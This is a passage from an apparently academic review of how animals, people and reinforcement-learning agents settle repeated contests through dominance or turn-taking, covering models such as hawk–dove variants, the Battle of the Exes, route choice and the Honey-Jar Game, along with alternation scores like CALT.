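With x = 0.6, this holds when the harm from an injury exceeds two-thirds of the prize's value. The common-sense rule, "fight if larger, retreat if smaller", is then stable. If the harm is less than that, both animals fight. If it is more than 1.5 times the prize's value, the reverse rule, under which larger animals give way to smaller ones, is also stable. Maynard Smith and Parker call this reverse rule "paradoxical" and doubt that it occurs in nature. In their related model, where the animals differ in how much they gain from winning, a population that starts out ignoring the difference can evolve the common-sense rule but not the paradoxical one.

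Ownership can settle a contest in the same way, with the owner fighting and the intruder retreating. If ownership changes hands often enough, this rule divides the prizes much as a coin flip would. A stronger intruder retreats from a weaker owner only if its expected loss from injury exceeds its expected gain from fighting. At x = 0.6, this again requires D to be above 1.5V. Much less damage is enough in the worked example because a player that refuses to yield also loses its future turns.

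Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment with hamadryas baboons that separates ownership from strength. The primatologist Hans Kummer put a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes, then let in a second male that had been watching. The second male left the pair alone. When Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used another female, the male that was there first again kept her. Strength alone would have favoured the same male both times, although Maynard Smith and Parker note that the owner may have had slightly more to lose.

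Matsumura and Kobayashi, in *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, extend a 1981 model by Peter Hammerstein, in which opponents may differ in both size and ownership. They add the option of sharing a divisible prize equally and fighting back if attacked. Equal sharing is stable if the stronger animal's expected payoff from a fight is less than V/2, which means

x < (V + 2D)/(2V + 2D)

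This matches the limit of 1/2 + c for very patient players, since both conditions come from comparing the payoff from fighting with half the prize. Here an animal that breaks the rule is resisted immediately, so the rule doesn't depend on patience. But Matsumura and Kobayashi find equal sharing more fragile than dominance. Once enough animals in one role attack, those in the other role do better to retreat than to fight back, and the population can shift to dominance.

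In their model, dominance can also outlast the strength that produced it. If an injury does twice as much harm as the prize does good, a challenger gains nothing by fighting as long as the dominant animal would still win more than a third of their fights. An ageing animal can therefore keep its position after it has become the weaker one, so an agent that always wins the resource isn't necessarily stronger.

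Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objects that what an animal stands to lose in a fight depends on the rule already in force. Suppose animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory has almost no chance of offspring. It then has almost nothing to lose from injury or death, so it has no reason to respect the rule. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It also applies to a rule based on adult size, since the smallest animal would always lose. A rule based on age is different because a young animal that yields to its elders can expect others to yield to it later.

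In the worked example c is fixed, and dominance is stable once q exceeds 1 − c. Grafen's argument suggests that this limit can be too low. If losing a fight means sitting out some rounds, a player that wins no prizes loses nothing by sitting out. For that player c falls to zero, so it keeps challenging as long as it has any chance of winning. Turn-taking avoids this because the weaker player gets prizes on its turns and would miss them if it had to sit out.

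### Unknown strength, learning, errors and more players

The worked example assumes that both players know q. If neither knows which of them is stronger, each expects to win half the fights and has the same reason to alternate as equally matched players do. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* fits this reasoning. Its simulated animals differed in strength and received noisy signals during a fight about which one was stronger. When the signals were noisier, turn-taking could evolve over more valuable prizes. Animals that took turns gave up their fights quickly, while those that formed dominance relationships fought longer, which let them identify the stronger one more reliably.

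Fights can therefore remove the ignorance that makes equal sharing attractive. Maynard Smith and Parker model this with a contest of up to five bouts, in which the result of each bout helps predict the next. Winning the prize adds 10 to an animal's payoff, while losing the first bout subtracts 1 and losing later bouts subtracts 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the stronger animal wins every bout, the loser of the first retreats immediately. If the stronger animal wins 70% of bouts, an animal gives up only when it loses the third. When the animals are equally strong, 28% give up after losing the first bout and the other 72% give up after losing the fourth.

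For learning agents, q can also change during training. If one agent improves faster and q rises from 0.55 to 0.62, alternation stops being stable at 0.574, but the two-to-one rota becomes stable only at 0.601. The pair would have to find a new rule just as the old one failed. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of fixed strength and models fighting ability as an evolving trait that changes both the chance of winning a fight and the cost of losing it.

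Errors lower the limits too. Suppose the player due to yield mistakenly takes the resource in a fraction e of rounds, and permanent fighting follows. Future turns are then less certain, so δ in the formula for alternation becomes δ(1 − e). An error rate of 5% lowers the limit from 0.574 to 0.561. The milder rule described earlier, under which the turn stays with its holder until the other player yields, avoids permanent fighting after a mistake.

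A threat can also be hard to learn because a successful one is rarely carried out. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, point out that a rule for settling contests is stable only if animals would do enough damage when they fight, yet in a stable population they normally never fight. A learner that never meets resistance has no recent evidence of how much it would lose by breaking the rule.

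With more than two players, the weaker ones may be able to avoid the strongest. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of reinforcement learners, mostly with 20 players each. In every round, each player visited another and the two contested a resource. If one took and the other yielded, the taker got 1 and the yielder got 0.4. If both yielded, each got 0.6. If both tried to take, they fought, and the higher-ranked player got f while the other got nothing. The players could base their choices on who was host and who was visitor. When they met at random, these roles worked much like a coin flip.

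When players met at random, the top-ranked player stopped following the convention once f reached 0.4, the payoff it could get by yielding, but most of the others still followed it. Near f = 0.7 the convention collapsed, and the top half of the group always took while the bottom half always yielded. When players could learn whom to visit, they avoided hosts that were likely to beat them, and most of the group kept the convention even at the highest values of f.

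Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on accumulated payoffs. Players that rose in rank became aggressive, lost their visitors and fell again, so over time everyone earned about the same. Payoffs even out because a player in their model earns less when nobody visits it. If there is only one prize and it stays in one place, avoiding the stronger player means giving up the prize.

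## People and simple learners in two-player contests

A rule can be stable without players ever finding it. Several experiments have tested whether pairs of people, and pairs of simple learning programs, settle on a convention in repeated contests. The players in each pair were equally fast and strong, so neither could win by being more capable.

### People in the Battle of the Exes

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them as they arrived. Each pair stayed together for either the ballistic form, in which neither player could change course, or the dynamic form, in which both could turn at any moment. The worse target always paid 1 cent. The better one paid 2 cents for some pairs, who played 60 rounds, and 4 cents for others, who played 50. The analysis covered 223 pairs, after some dropped out or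 stopped paying attention.

| Form | Better target pays | Pairs | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic | 2 cents | 52 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Ballistic | 4 cents | 56 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Dynamic | 2 cents | 46 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Dynamic | 4 cents | 69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Efficiency is the share of the available money that a pair earned. Every round without a tie paid out in full, so these figures mean that people tied in about 30% of ballistic rounds and 16% of dynamic ones. Players who chose at random would tie in half of them. Players who followed the symmetric equilibrium of a single round would tie 56% of the time when the better target paid 2 cents and 68% when it paid 4, because both would go to that target too often.

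Fairness is the smaller number of wins divided by the larger, where a win means getting the better target. A score of 0.5 therefore means that one player won twice as often as the other. The average of 0.69 in the dynamic form is weak evidence of sharing, since two players choosing at random for 50 rounds would average about 0.74. Averages also hide differences between pairs, because the scores were bimodal to varying degrees, as would happen if some pairs shared evenly while one player dominated in others.

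Hawkins and Goldstone measured the stability of each pair's behaviour by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of an event given what happened just before, averaged over the rounds. Low surprisal means the behaviour was predictable. They recorded each round in two ways, by who got the better target and by who went to the top of the screen. Alternation looks regular in the first record and random in the second. The reverse is true when one player always goes to the top and the other to the bottom. For each pair, they used whichever record gave the lower surprisal. The top-and-bottom rule was more common in the ballistic form.

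The size of the prize had no significant effect on stability in the ballistic form but a large effect in the dynamic form. Efficiency and fairness in the dynamic form were the same at both sizes. Hawkins and Goldstone conclude that when little was at stake, players could avoid each other on the spot in every round and had less need for a lasting rule.

The timing of the disputes supports this. When both players headed for the better target, Hawkins and Goldstone measured how much of the round passed before one of them turned away. Pairs playing for 4 cents had longer disputes at first, but shorter ones after about a fifth of the game. Bhaskar's argument predicts the longer early disputes, since the better role was worth more. The shorter later disputes show that the players had come to expect who would yield, though this would also happen under dominance.

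Pairs playing for 2 cents began to dispute for longer again in the last few rounds. They may have done so because a player in the dynamic form can take the last prize out of turn, with no later round in which the other could respond. The other player can see this coming and does better to turn away and take 1 cent than to tie. In the payoff-table game, a player gains nothing by going out of turn, because the other is already going to the same shop. However, pairs playing for 4 cents did not show this change.

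### People choosing between two roads

In the Battle of the Exes, a player who yields gets more than one who ties. Helbing and colleagues tested people in a game where a player who yields to a rival gets less than one who also contests. Two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each gets 0 points. If they split up, the one on the freeway gets 300 and the one on the side road loses 100. If both take the side road, each loses 200.

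This is almost the costly contest from the theory of equal players. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in that contest and multiplying by 100 gives the same numbers, except that each player would lose 100 points instead of 200 if both yielded. Alternation averages 100 points per round and is again an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3.

Of 24 pairs who played at least 300 rounds, 17 settled into lasting alternation. During the first 50 rounds the players' average payoffs clustered near 0, but between rounds 250 and 300 the most common average was close to 100. One pair, which Helbing and colleagues present as representative, began alternating regularly only after about round 220. Three of the 24 pairs took turns in longer blocks instead of switching every round.

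The players' instructions also hinted that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". Players with this hint changed roads 75% more often than players in control experiments. Without it, therefore, fewer than 17 in 24 pairs would probably find alternation in the same time.

To see why changing roads matters, suppose that the players change independently, in fractions r₁ and r₂ of the rounds. They both change in a fraction r₁r₂ of the rounds, and in half of those cases they move in opposite directions and exchange roads. The average wait for such an exchange is therefore

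T = 2 / (r₁r₂)

If each player changes once in ten rounds, they wait 200 rounds on average. If both change 75% more often, they wait about 65. The experiments agreed well with this formula.

One exchange was usually not enough to establish lasting alternation. A player who has just had the freeway can stay there instead of taking its turn on the side road. If the partner keeps alternating, both get 0 in that round, so the player avoids losing 100. By always staying on the freeway, the player averages 150 points per round instead of 100, while the partner loses an average of 50. One participant did this for a while, and the partner kept taking turns. The curve that Helbing and colleagues fitted to their data implies that the pairs that succeeded needed a median of about seven exchanges before alternation lasted.

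Some players changed roads so rarely that alternation did not start within the experiment. In one such pair, the player who changed less often earned more. The best predictor of success was how often the players changed roads after both had taken the freeway and received 0. One player had to leave the freeway and lose 100 points without knowing whether the other would return the favour. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2010) argue that most learning algorithms do poorly in some important repeated games because they fail to make such profitable compromises. They argue that an agent has to take calculated risks while limiting its losses.

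People who already knew about alternation needed much less time to establish it. When two pairs that had learned to alternate joined in a four-player version, they always began alternating quickly. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, found that pairs in a colour-matching task formed conventions faster when one member had experience. The new convention did not copy the experienced player's old one, so that player carried over knowledge of how to coordinate. However, the players in this task had no conflict of interest, since both scored only by choosing the same colour.

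### A learning rule that finds alternation

Helbing and colleagues also built simulated players. They first tried a standard evolutionary model, the game-dynamical equations, but it predicted that both players would keep taking the freeway. Their second model is a form of "win-stay, lose-shift": an agent keeps a response that has done well and replaces one that has not. In each round an agent does the following:

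1. It notes which road it has just taken and how many agents were on the freeway. With two agents there are four possible situations.
2. It looks up its response to that situation, which is always a definite choice of road.
3. It works out its average payoff since it was last in the same situation. If this is lower than its average over the last two rounds, it reverses the response.
4. It may also reverse the response at random, with a probability ν that depends on how well it has been doing.

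With the payoffs of the route-choice game, this probability is

ν = 0.25 × (100 − P̄) / 300

where P̄ is the agent's average payoff over the last two rounds, and ν is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. An agent that has averaged −200 reverses its response a quarter of the time. At an average of 0 it does so one time in twelve, and at 100 it stops experimenting.

The agents start on the freeway, stay there, and return to it whenever they have left. To alternate, each has to change one response and leave the freeway after having it to itself. First, a random reversal sends one agent onto the side road. The other receives 300, which brings its average over two rounds to 150. This is usually more than it has averaged since it last had the freeway alone, so step 3 makes it leave in the next round. An unusually high payoff can thus lead an agent to yield even though it is not trying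 to repay the other.

Alternation needs nearly deterministic behaviour because the agents must make opposite choices in every round. If each agent independently departs from the pattern in 10% of rounds, at least one departs in 19%, and an unbroken run lasts about five rounds on average. If each departs in only 1% of rounds, a run lasts about fifty. When one agent departs, both choose the same road and then have to re-establish the pattern.

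However, fully deterministic agents start with the same habits, and they never learned to alternate in the simulations without random reversals. The formula for ν deals with both problems by making the agents' behavior very random while they earn little and not random at all once they alternate.

The number of rounds the agents average over matters. They use two, and under perfect alternation a two-round average is always 100. A three-round average would swing between 33 and 167, so the agent would at times start experimenting again or reject a response that was working. Helbing and colleagues report that averaging over an odd number of rounds could occasionally cause alternation to break down, as could randomness that never fell to zero.

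The simulated agents developed alternation much as the people did, even though Helbing and colleagues did not tune the model to match the human data. The fitted curve implies a median of about five exchanges before lasting alternation began, compared with seven for people. As predicted, the same rule also produced simultaneous cooperation in one of their two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and alternation in the other.

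But the agents also had help, because the formula for ν includes the number 100, the highest average payoff that the pair can reach. They therefore stop experimenting when there is nothing better to find. The human players learned the same number from their instructions. An agent that learned only from its own rewards would have to decide when to stop searching without knowing this maximum.

### Q-learners that see the last outcome

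Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla used ordinary Q-learning in the Battle of the Exes. Their agents observe only the outcome of the last round in the ballistic form of the game. In the dynamic form, they also observe each agent's vertical position on the screen.

In the ballistic form, the agents could always reach turn-taking if the discount factor γ was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and training lasted more than 100,000 episodes. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla describe these results as still in progress. They say that people need around 25 rounds and cite Hawkins and Goldstone, whose article does not give that figure. But the human experiment lasted only 50 or 60 rounds, so any pair of people that learned to take turns needed far fewer rounds than the agents.

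Alternation in this game is an equilibrium however little the players care about the future, so the need for such a high γ must come from the difficulty of learning to alternate. Early in training, each agent faces a partner that acts almost at random. With payoffs of 3 and 2, choosing the better shop then earns an agent 1.5 on average and the worse one 1, whatever happened in the previous round. Both agents therefore favor the better shop at first, and they tie there. Alternating benefits them only once both have learned to use their memory in compatible ways.

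In the dynamic form, the agents learned to keep changing direction, putting off their decision indefinitely. Episodes grew so long that Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla had to impose a time limit, after which both agents got nothing. When the researchers raised γ to 0.99, turn-taking disappeared.

A likely reason is that waiting reduces the value of the larger reward too little. Suppose that an agent can have 2 now, or 3 later if its partner gives way, and that rewards are discounted by γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, the larger reward is worth less than the smaller one if it is four steps away. With γ = 0.99, it is worth more for up to 40 steps, so both agents have a reason to hold out. A high discount factor thus helps the agents take later rounds into account, but in the dynamic form it also makes them slower to yield within a round.

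### Loss aversion as an aid to alternation

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then added their loss-aversion penalty to the reward, so that agent i learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(0, Rⱼ − Rᵢ) − β max(0, Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

where rᵢ is its actual reward, and Rᵢ and Rⱼ are what it and its partner have earned over the last two rounds. The weight α applies when the agent is behind and β when it is ahead. They call the case β = 0 pure loss aversion, since only falling behind then reduces the reward.

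One hundred pairs of learners trained for 10,000 episodes, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.3. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, fairness rose towards 1 in both forms of the game, and sooner than without the penalty. The learners also stopped endlessly changing direction. Turn-taking was the only outcome in many parts of the tested range of α and β, though some pairs still tied forever.

With payoffs of 3 and 2, the loser under dominance would gain 0.5 per round by changing to alternation. The penalty raises that gain to 1.5 when α = 0.5. When α = 1, the loser would get no benefit from the worse shop.

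Using two rounds for the comparison also favours strict alternation over other fair rules. Agents that alternate strictly incur no penalty. If they took turns in blocks of two or followed a fair coin, each would incur an average penalty of 0.25 per round with α = 0.5, because it would sometimes lose twice in a row. If the comparison covered only the latest round, even strict alternation would penalise whichever agent had just yielded. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla say that using two rounds was important for their results. The agents therefore learned a pattern whose two-round period the designer had built into the penalty.

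Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's fairness ratio uses only the total number of high rewards each agent has received, so a score of 1 does not prove that the agents alternated. The score would also be 1 if one agent won fifty times in a row and the other then won the next fifty. Thousands of rounds of random play would give a score close to 1. The ratio is also set to 1 if neither agent has ever received the high reward, as when the two always tie.

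In the ballistic form, the agents' memory provides some further evidence. Once they have stopped exploring and their estimates have settled, they respond the same way whenever the last outcome is the same. If they then share the better shop equally, they must either alternate strictly or repeat a cycle in which each wins once and then they tie. Efficiency would distinguish the two patterns, because a pair in that cycle ties and gets nothing in a third of the rounds.

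Learners can also come to take turns when they have to equalise their payoffs. Nowé, Parent and Verbeeck (2001) studied such learners in *Social Agents Playing a Periodical Policy*. They point out that a fixed equilibrium is often unfair to some agent, and that acting at random does not guarantee coordination. Their agents instead develop periodical policies, in which the pattern of play changes over time, as a side effect of the fairness conditions. They applied the method to simple one-step games and to job scheduling, where agents do not all act at the same time.

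Turn-taking follows easily if whichever agent is ahead steps back. Suppose A gets the better shop and leads 3 to 2. A then steps back, B gets the better shop, and both have 5. They now need a way to break the tie, and if ties always go to A, they alternate. Each agent must know what the other has earned and act on the difference. The agents learn the rotation from a preference for equality that the designer gave them.

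### Agents with a reflex to avoid each other

In *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) approached the dynamic form differently. In their simulated robots, a learner chooses a target before each round and a reflex steers the robot during it.

The reflex connects pairs of left and right sensors to the robot's two wheels. A target on the right speeds up the left wheel and slows the right one, so the robot turns towards it. The sensors that detect the other robot are connected the opposite way, so each robot turns away from the other. The robots can therefore avoid collisions before they learn anything.

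The learner remembers only whether the last round ended in a high reward, a low reward or a tie. It can choose the high target, the low target or neither. If it chooses neither, the reflex alone steers towards both. The learner uses an actor-critic algorithm, in which the critic estimates the value of each situation and the actor makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. The discount factor is only 0.40.

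Freire and colleagues ran 50 pairs under each of the four conditions of the human experiment, for the same number of rounds.

| Form | Better target pays | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic | 2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Ballistic | 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Dynamic | 2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| Dynamic | 4 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.09 |

In the dynamic form, the agents' efficiency and fairness came close to people's. In the ballistic form, where the reflex was switched off, the agents tied slightly more often than random players would, while people tied in only about 30% of rounds. The agents were much less predictable than people in every condition, though both were most predictable in the dynamic form with the larger prize. The match on efficiency and fairness is less impressive than it looks, because Freire and colleagues fitted the learner's parameters to the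 same human data.

They also tested the learner and the reflex separately in the dynamic form. The learner alone reached an efficiency of about 0.46, and the reflex alone reached 0.46 with the larger prize and 0.51 with the smaller one. Together they reached 0.88 with the larger prize and 0.86 with the smaller one. The reflex can turn one robot aside when both choose the same target, and the learner can send them to different targets when the reflex alone would leave them in each other's way. Some pairs formed conventions, and Freire and colleagues show one pair that alternated and one in which the same robot kept winning. But the high efficiency of the whole group could also come from robots avoiding each other separately in each round, without a convention.

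The learning rule itself helps to explain why their behaviour stayed unpredictable. The actor keeps a score C for each action in each situation, starting at 0, and chooses an action with probability

(C + 1) / (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + 3)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the scores of the three actions. The actor's learning rate is three times the critic's. If an agent always takes the same action in a situation, that action's score therefore approaches three times the value of the situation and then stops growing. Suppose the better target pays 4 and a pair has alternated perfectly from the start. Each agent would still choose the high target on its turn with a probability of only about 0.89, and the low target when due to yield with a probability of 0.84. With a better target worth 2, these figures fall to 0.83 and 0.79.

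The agents are thus too random to keep up long runs of alternation, especially when the prize is small. Larger rewards make their choices more deterministic, whether or not they need a convention more. This could explain why stability differs between the two prize sizes, at least among the robots. Freire and colleagues found that the agents also chose "neither" less often as the better reward rose from 1 to 32 times the worse one.

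### What each learner had to work with

| Players | Memory | Weight on the future | Sight of the other's movement | Penalty for falling behind | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Battle of the Exes | their own | their own | dynamic form only | none in the payoffs | some pairs, within 50–60 rounds |
| People, route choice | their own | their own, plus a hint | no | none in the payoffs | 17 of 24 pairs, most within 300 rounds |
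| Agents of Helbing and colleagues | last outcome and recent average payoffs | none | no | none | within about 300 rounds |
| Plain Q-learners, ballistic | last outcome | γ above 0.995 | no | none | after more than 100,000 rounds |
| Plain Q-learners, dynamic | last outcome | γ of 0.99 | yes | none | none |
| Loss-averse Q-learners | last outcome, with two rounds of earnings in the reward | γ of 0.9 | dynamic form only | yes | within 10,000 rounds |
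| Agents of Freire and colleagues | last outcome | γ of 0.40 | dynamic form only, through the reflex | none | some pairs, within 50 rounds |

All the artificial agents could remember the last outcome, which is enough for two players to alternate, so something other than memory must explain the large differences in learning time. Foresight is not the main cause, since Helbing and colleagues' agents learned hundreds of times faster than the plain Q-learners without estimating future rewards. Those agents adjust only four responses, each a choice between two roads, and follow a rule that stops their experiments at the right moment. A Q-learner has to estimate the value of each action while its partner's behaviour keeps changing.

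Seeing the other player move had mixed effects. It helped people avoid ties, and it helped Freire's robots because their reflex determined how they responded. The plain Q-learners had to learn a response, and they learned to hesitate. More information can also delay people in forming a convention, as it did in Mohan and Biro's colour-matching task, where some players could see their partner's screen and some knew more about the scoring.

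People also came to these games already knowing what it means to take turns. Freire and colleagues suggest that people can apply turn-taking as a single general idea, whereas their agents have to learn separately what to do after each outcome. But most players in the route-choice experiments did not see at first that a regular pattern would benefit them, and found it only by trial and error.

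## Three to ten learners, measured against chance

All the learners so far played in pairs. Papadopoulos and colleagues had groups of up to ten compete in the Honey-Jar Game and compared them with agents that acted at random. At every group size, the learners took turns less well than the random agents. The interpretation of this result depends on the rules of the game, how the score works and which part of training the score covers.

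### The rules of the Honey-Jar Game

Each agent has a path of three positions: a start, a middle and an end, where the honey is. At every step, the agents choose at the same time whether to move one position forward or stay. The episode ends when at least one agent reaches the end, and all the agents return to the start.

An agent that arrives alone earns 100, and a tie among all n agents earns nothing. In a smaller tie, each tied agent earns a fixed share, which is 100/n in one version of the game and 100/n² in the other. With three agents, that is about 33 or 11. With two agents, every tie includes both, so the two versions are the same.

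Within a single episode, an agent never does worse by racing (moving at every step). It earns 100 if no other agent arrives at the second step, a share if some but not all of the others do, and nothing if they all do. In that last case, it would also have earned nothing by waiting.

Under a rotation, each agent averages 100/n per episode. In the version with shares of 100/n, the racers average the same amount if one agent always holds back and the rest always race, so only the agent left out would gain from taking turns. In the version with shares of 100/n², the racers receive n times as much from a rotation as from tying.

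### Why equal totals mislead

A group's fairness ratio is the lowest number of wins by any agent divided by the highest. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had two agents move or stay at random for 10,000 episodes, the ratio was 0.97. Neither agent had learned anything. Their totals were close because random wins even out over thousands of episodes.

For the same reason, the ratio drops when there are fewer wins. Ten random agents scored 0.85 although none had an advantage, because each won alone only about 190 times. The ratio also depends only on the highest and lowest win totals, so totals of 100, 100 and 50 give the same 0.5 as totals of 100, 50 and 50.

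One variant of the ratio counts every arrival, including ties, so agents that collide in every episode get a perfect score. Another compares total rewards. The variants can give opposite results. Among three learners playing for shares of 100/n, the reward ratio fell from 0.92 without memory to 0.64 with it, while the ratio of wins rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The low reward ratio came from one agent that won alone about as often as the others but took part in fewer ties.

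### A score for taking turns

In the ideal pattern, which Papadopoulos and colleagues call Perfect Alternation, each of the n agents wins alone exactly once in every n episodes. If this holds for any n consecutive episodes, the order has to repeat, so A B C A B C qualifies but A B C C B A does not.

They measure how close a group comes to this ideal with six alternation scores, each of which equals 1 under Perfect Alternation. The main one, CALT, looks at every window of n consecutive episodes and gives it the value

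β = (f/τ)² × Σ(n − Y) / [n(n − 1)]

where f is the number of different agents that reached the honey at least once in the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and Y is the number of agents that arrived in a given episode. The sum runs over the n episodes in the window. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents tie. CALT is the average of β over all the windows.

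A companion paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), scores two invented records of six episodes with three agents. Brackets mark a tie.

| Record | f | τ | (f/τ)² | Σ(n − Y) | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A B C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 × 6/6 = 1 |
| A A (BC) A A (BC) | 3 | 4 | 0.5625 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 0.5625 × 5/6 = 0.47 |

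The four windows in each record all have the same value. In the second record, A takes every sole win, yet the score is 0.47, well above the 0.36 that three random agents get. A moderately high CALT therefore doesn't prove that agents are taking turns. A stricter score, AALT, counts the agents that won alone exactly once in a window and divides by τ. The second record's AALT is 0.

A low CALT doesn't rule out a convention either. Two agents that used a fair coin to decide who won each episode, and never collided, would average only 0.625, because the same agent would win both episodes in half of the windows, and each of those windows scores 0.25.

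The chance baseline for two random agents can be calculated by hand. They arrive at different times in 22 out of 27 episodes on average. Both episodes have a sole winner in 66% of two-episode windows, and these windows score 0.625 on average. Another 30% have one win and one tie and score 0.22, while windows with two ties score zero. Weighting these scores by how often they occur gives 0.48, close to the 0.486 that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured.

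The companion paper also proposes Rotational Periodicity, a measure that is faster to compute. It averages two scores for each agent, one for the number of sole wins and one for the mean wait between them. In 30 test cases it ranked the groups almost exactly as CALT did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But an agent's waits add up to the number of episodes it did not win, so in a long record the mean wait depends almost entirely on the number of wins. The record A A A A B B B B gets a perfect 1 on this measure and 0.36 on CALT. Like the fairness ratio, Rotational Periodicity therefore largely ignores the order of wins, and its agreement with CALT probably reflects how much the test groups differed in their number of sole wins.

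### How the learners scored

Each agent was an independent tabular Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.999. Its exploration rate ε fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.004 over the first three quarters of training. Agents without memory saw only every agent's position. Agents with memory also saw a flag for each agent, equal to 1 if that agent had won the previous episode alone.

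The table gives the CALT scores for shares of 100/n. The last column gives the highest score that agents without memory could reach with fixed deterministic policies. This score is derived in the next part.

| Agents | Training episodes | Chance | Learners without memory | Learners with memory | Limit for fixed policies without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.486 | 0.315 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
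| 3 | 4,721 | 0.359 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 31,839 | 0.243 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 174,583 | 0.147 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 385,281 | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

The learners also earned less than the random agents. Without memory, two learners collected 67% of the available reward and three collected 52%, while random agents collected 82% and 87%, respectively.

With two learners, one ended up always winning. The larger groups failed differently, as EALT, another of the six scores, shows. EALT multiplies the number of episodes in a window that had a sole winner by the number of different agents that arrived, then divides by n². If every episode had a sole winner, EALT would be at least 1/n (0.2 for five agents and 0.1 for ten), even if one agent won them all. Without memory, five learners scored 0.087 and ten scored 0.014, so most of their episodes must have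 ended in ties. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that the learners concentrated access to the prize, which describes the pairs better than the larger groups.

### Whole training runs and final policies

Once agents without memory have fixed deterministic policies, every episode ends the same way. If k agents arrive each time, then f/τ is 1/n and

CALT = (n − k) / [n²(n − 1)]

This is highest when k = 1, where it equals 1/n². All the scores for learners without memory are above that limit, so they must include the earlier episodes in which the agents were still exploring. With two agents, for example, a pair in which one always wins scores 0.25, but the reported score is 0.315. The loser also earned about half as much as the winner over the whole run, which would be impossible if the figures covered only the end of training.

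The scores therefore mix learned behaviour with a good deal of random behaviour, since ε averaged about 0.34 over all episodes. Papadopoulos and colleagues also plotted CALT during training for agents with memory. It rose at first, then fell below the chance baseline as exploration faded, so the final policies were worse at taking turns than the averages suggest.

The limit of 1/n² is also below chance at every group size, so agents without memory were bound to fall below chance once they settled on fixed policies, however well they had learned. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that a deterministic policy need not fall below chance, since Perfect Alternation is deterministic. But only the agents with memory could follow a policy like that, so the comparison with chance is a fair test only of them.

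### Why agents with memory also failed

The agents with memory did not learn to rotate in a fixed order, though they could have done so if each had raced when the one before it had just won. After a tie, all their flags are 0, so the first agent in the order could have restarted the rotation by racing whenever that happened.

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that the reward for yielding comes too late for an agent to connect it with having yielded. Discounting can't be the reason. When agents take turns, each episode lasts two steps, so even with ten agents the next win is at most twenty steps away and keeps 98% of its value. A more likely obstacle is that each race is a separate episode, so standard Q-learning leaves later wins out of an agent's value estimates.

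Another proposed explanation is greed, which fits the rules well. An agent that considers only the current episode has no reason to hold back, because racing never earns it less. Random agents stay put half the time, which spreads out their arrivals and lets more of them win alone.

Cutting the share for a tie from 100/n to 100/n² changed the scores by only a few percent, even though it makes a rotation far more attractive than tying. This suggests that the learners weren't weighing ties against a rotation. In the companion paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried splitting the 100 equally among all the agents that arrived together. Two agents could then earn 50 each by always tying, as much as by taking turns, and their CALT fell from 0.315 to 0.230. With ten agents, the change had almost no effect.

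They also point out that each agent learns while the others are still changing, and that all the agents stop exploring at the same time. The group may then lock into a pattern that no single agent can improve by changing its own behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect. One way to isolate it would be to have the agents stop exploring at different times.

Memory raised the scores of the larger groups. With ten agents, CALT was 0.048 with memory and 0.016 without, and EALT was 0.166 with memory, close to the 0.183 expected by chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues credit the memory itself in the first paper, but in the companion paper they suggest instead that the agents had too many states to visit them all, which made their wins more variable. If so, the agents may have been closer to random play without being any closer to taking turns. Replacing the flags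 with random ones would show which explanation is right. If the number of states were the cause, random flags would raise the scores just as much.

### How far the result reaches

Two agents trained for only 1,000 episodes, and exploration was falling for 750 of them. The plain Q-learners of Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, with similar learning parameters, needed more than a hundred times as many episodes to take turns in the Battle of the Exes. The games differ, so that figure may not apply here, but the failure of two agents with memory is weak evidence that they would also fail with longer training.

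Ten agents trained for 385,281 episodes, but a rotation among ten is much harder to find. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the training lengths by a rule of thumb that balances the growing number of states against the computation required. They say pilot runs with other schedules gave similar trends.

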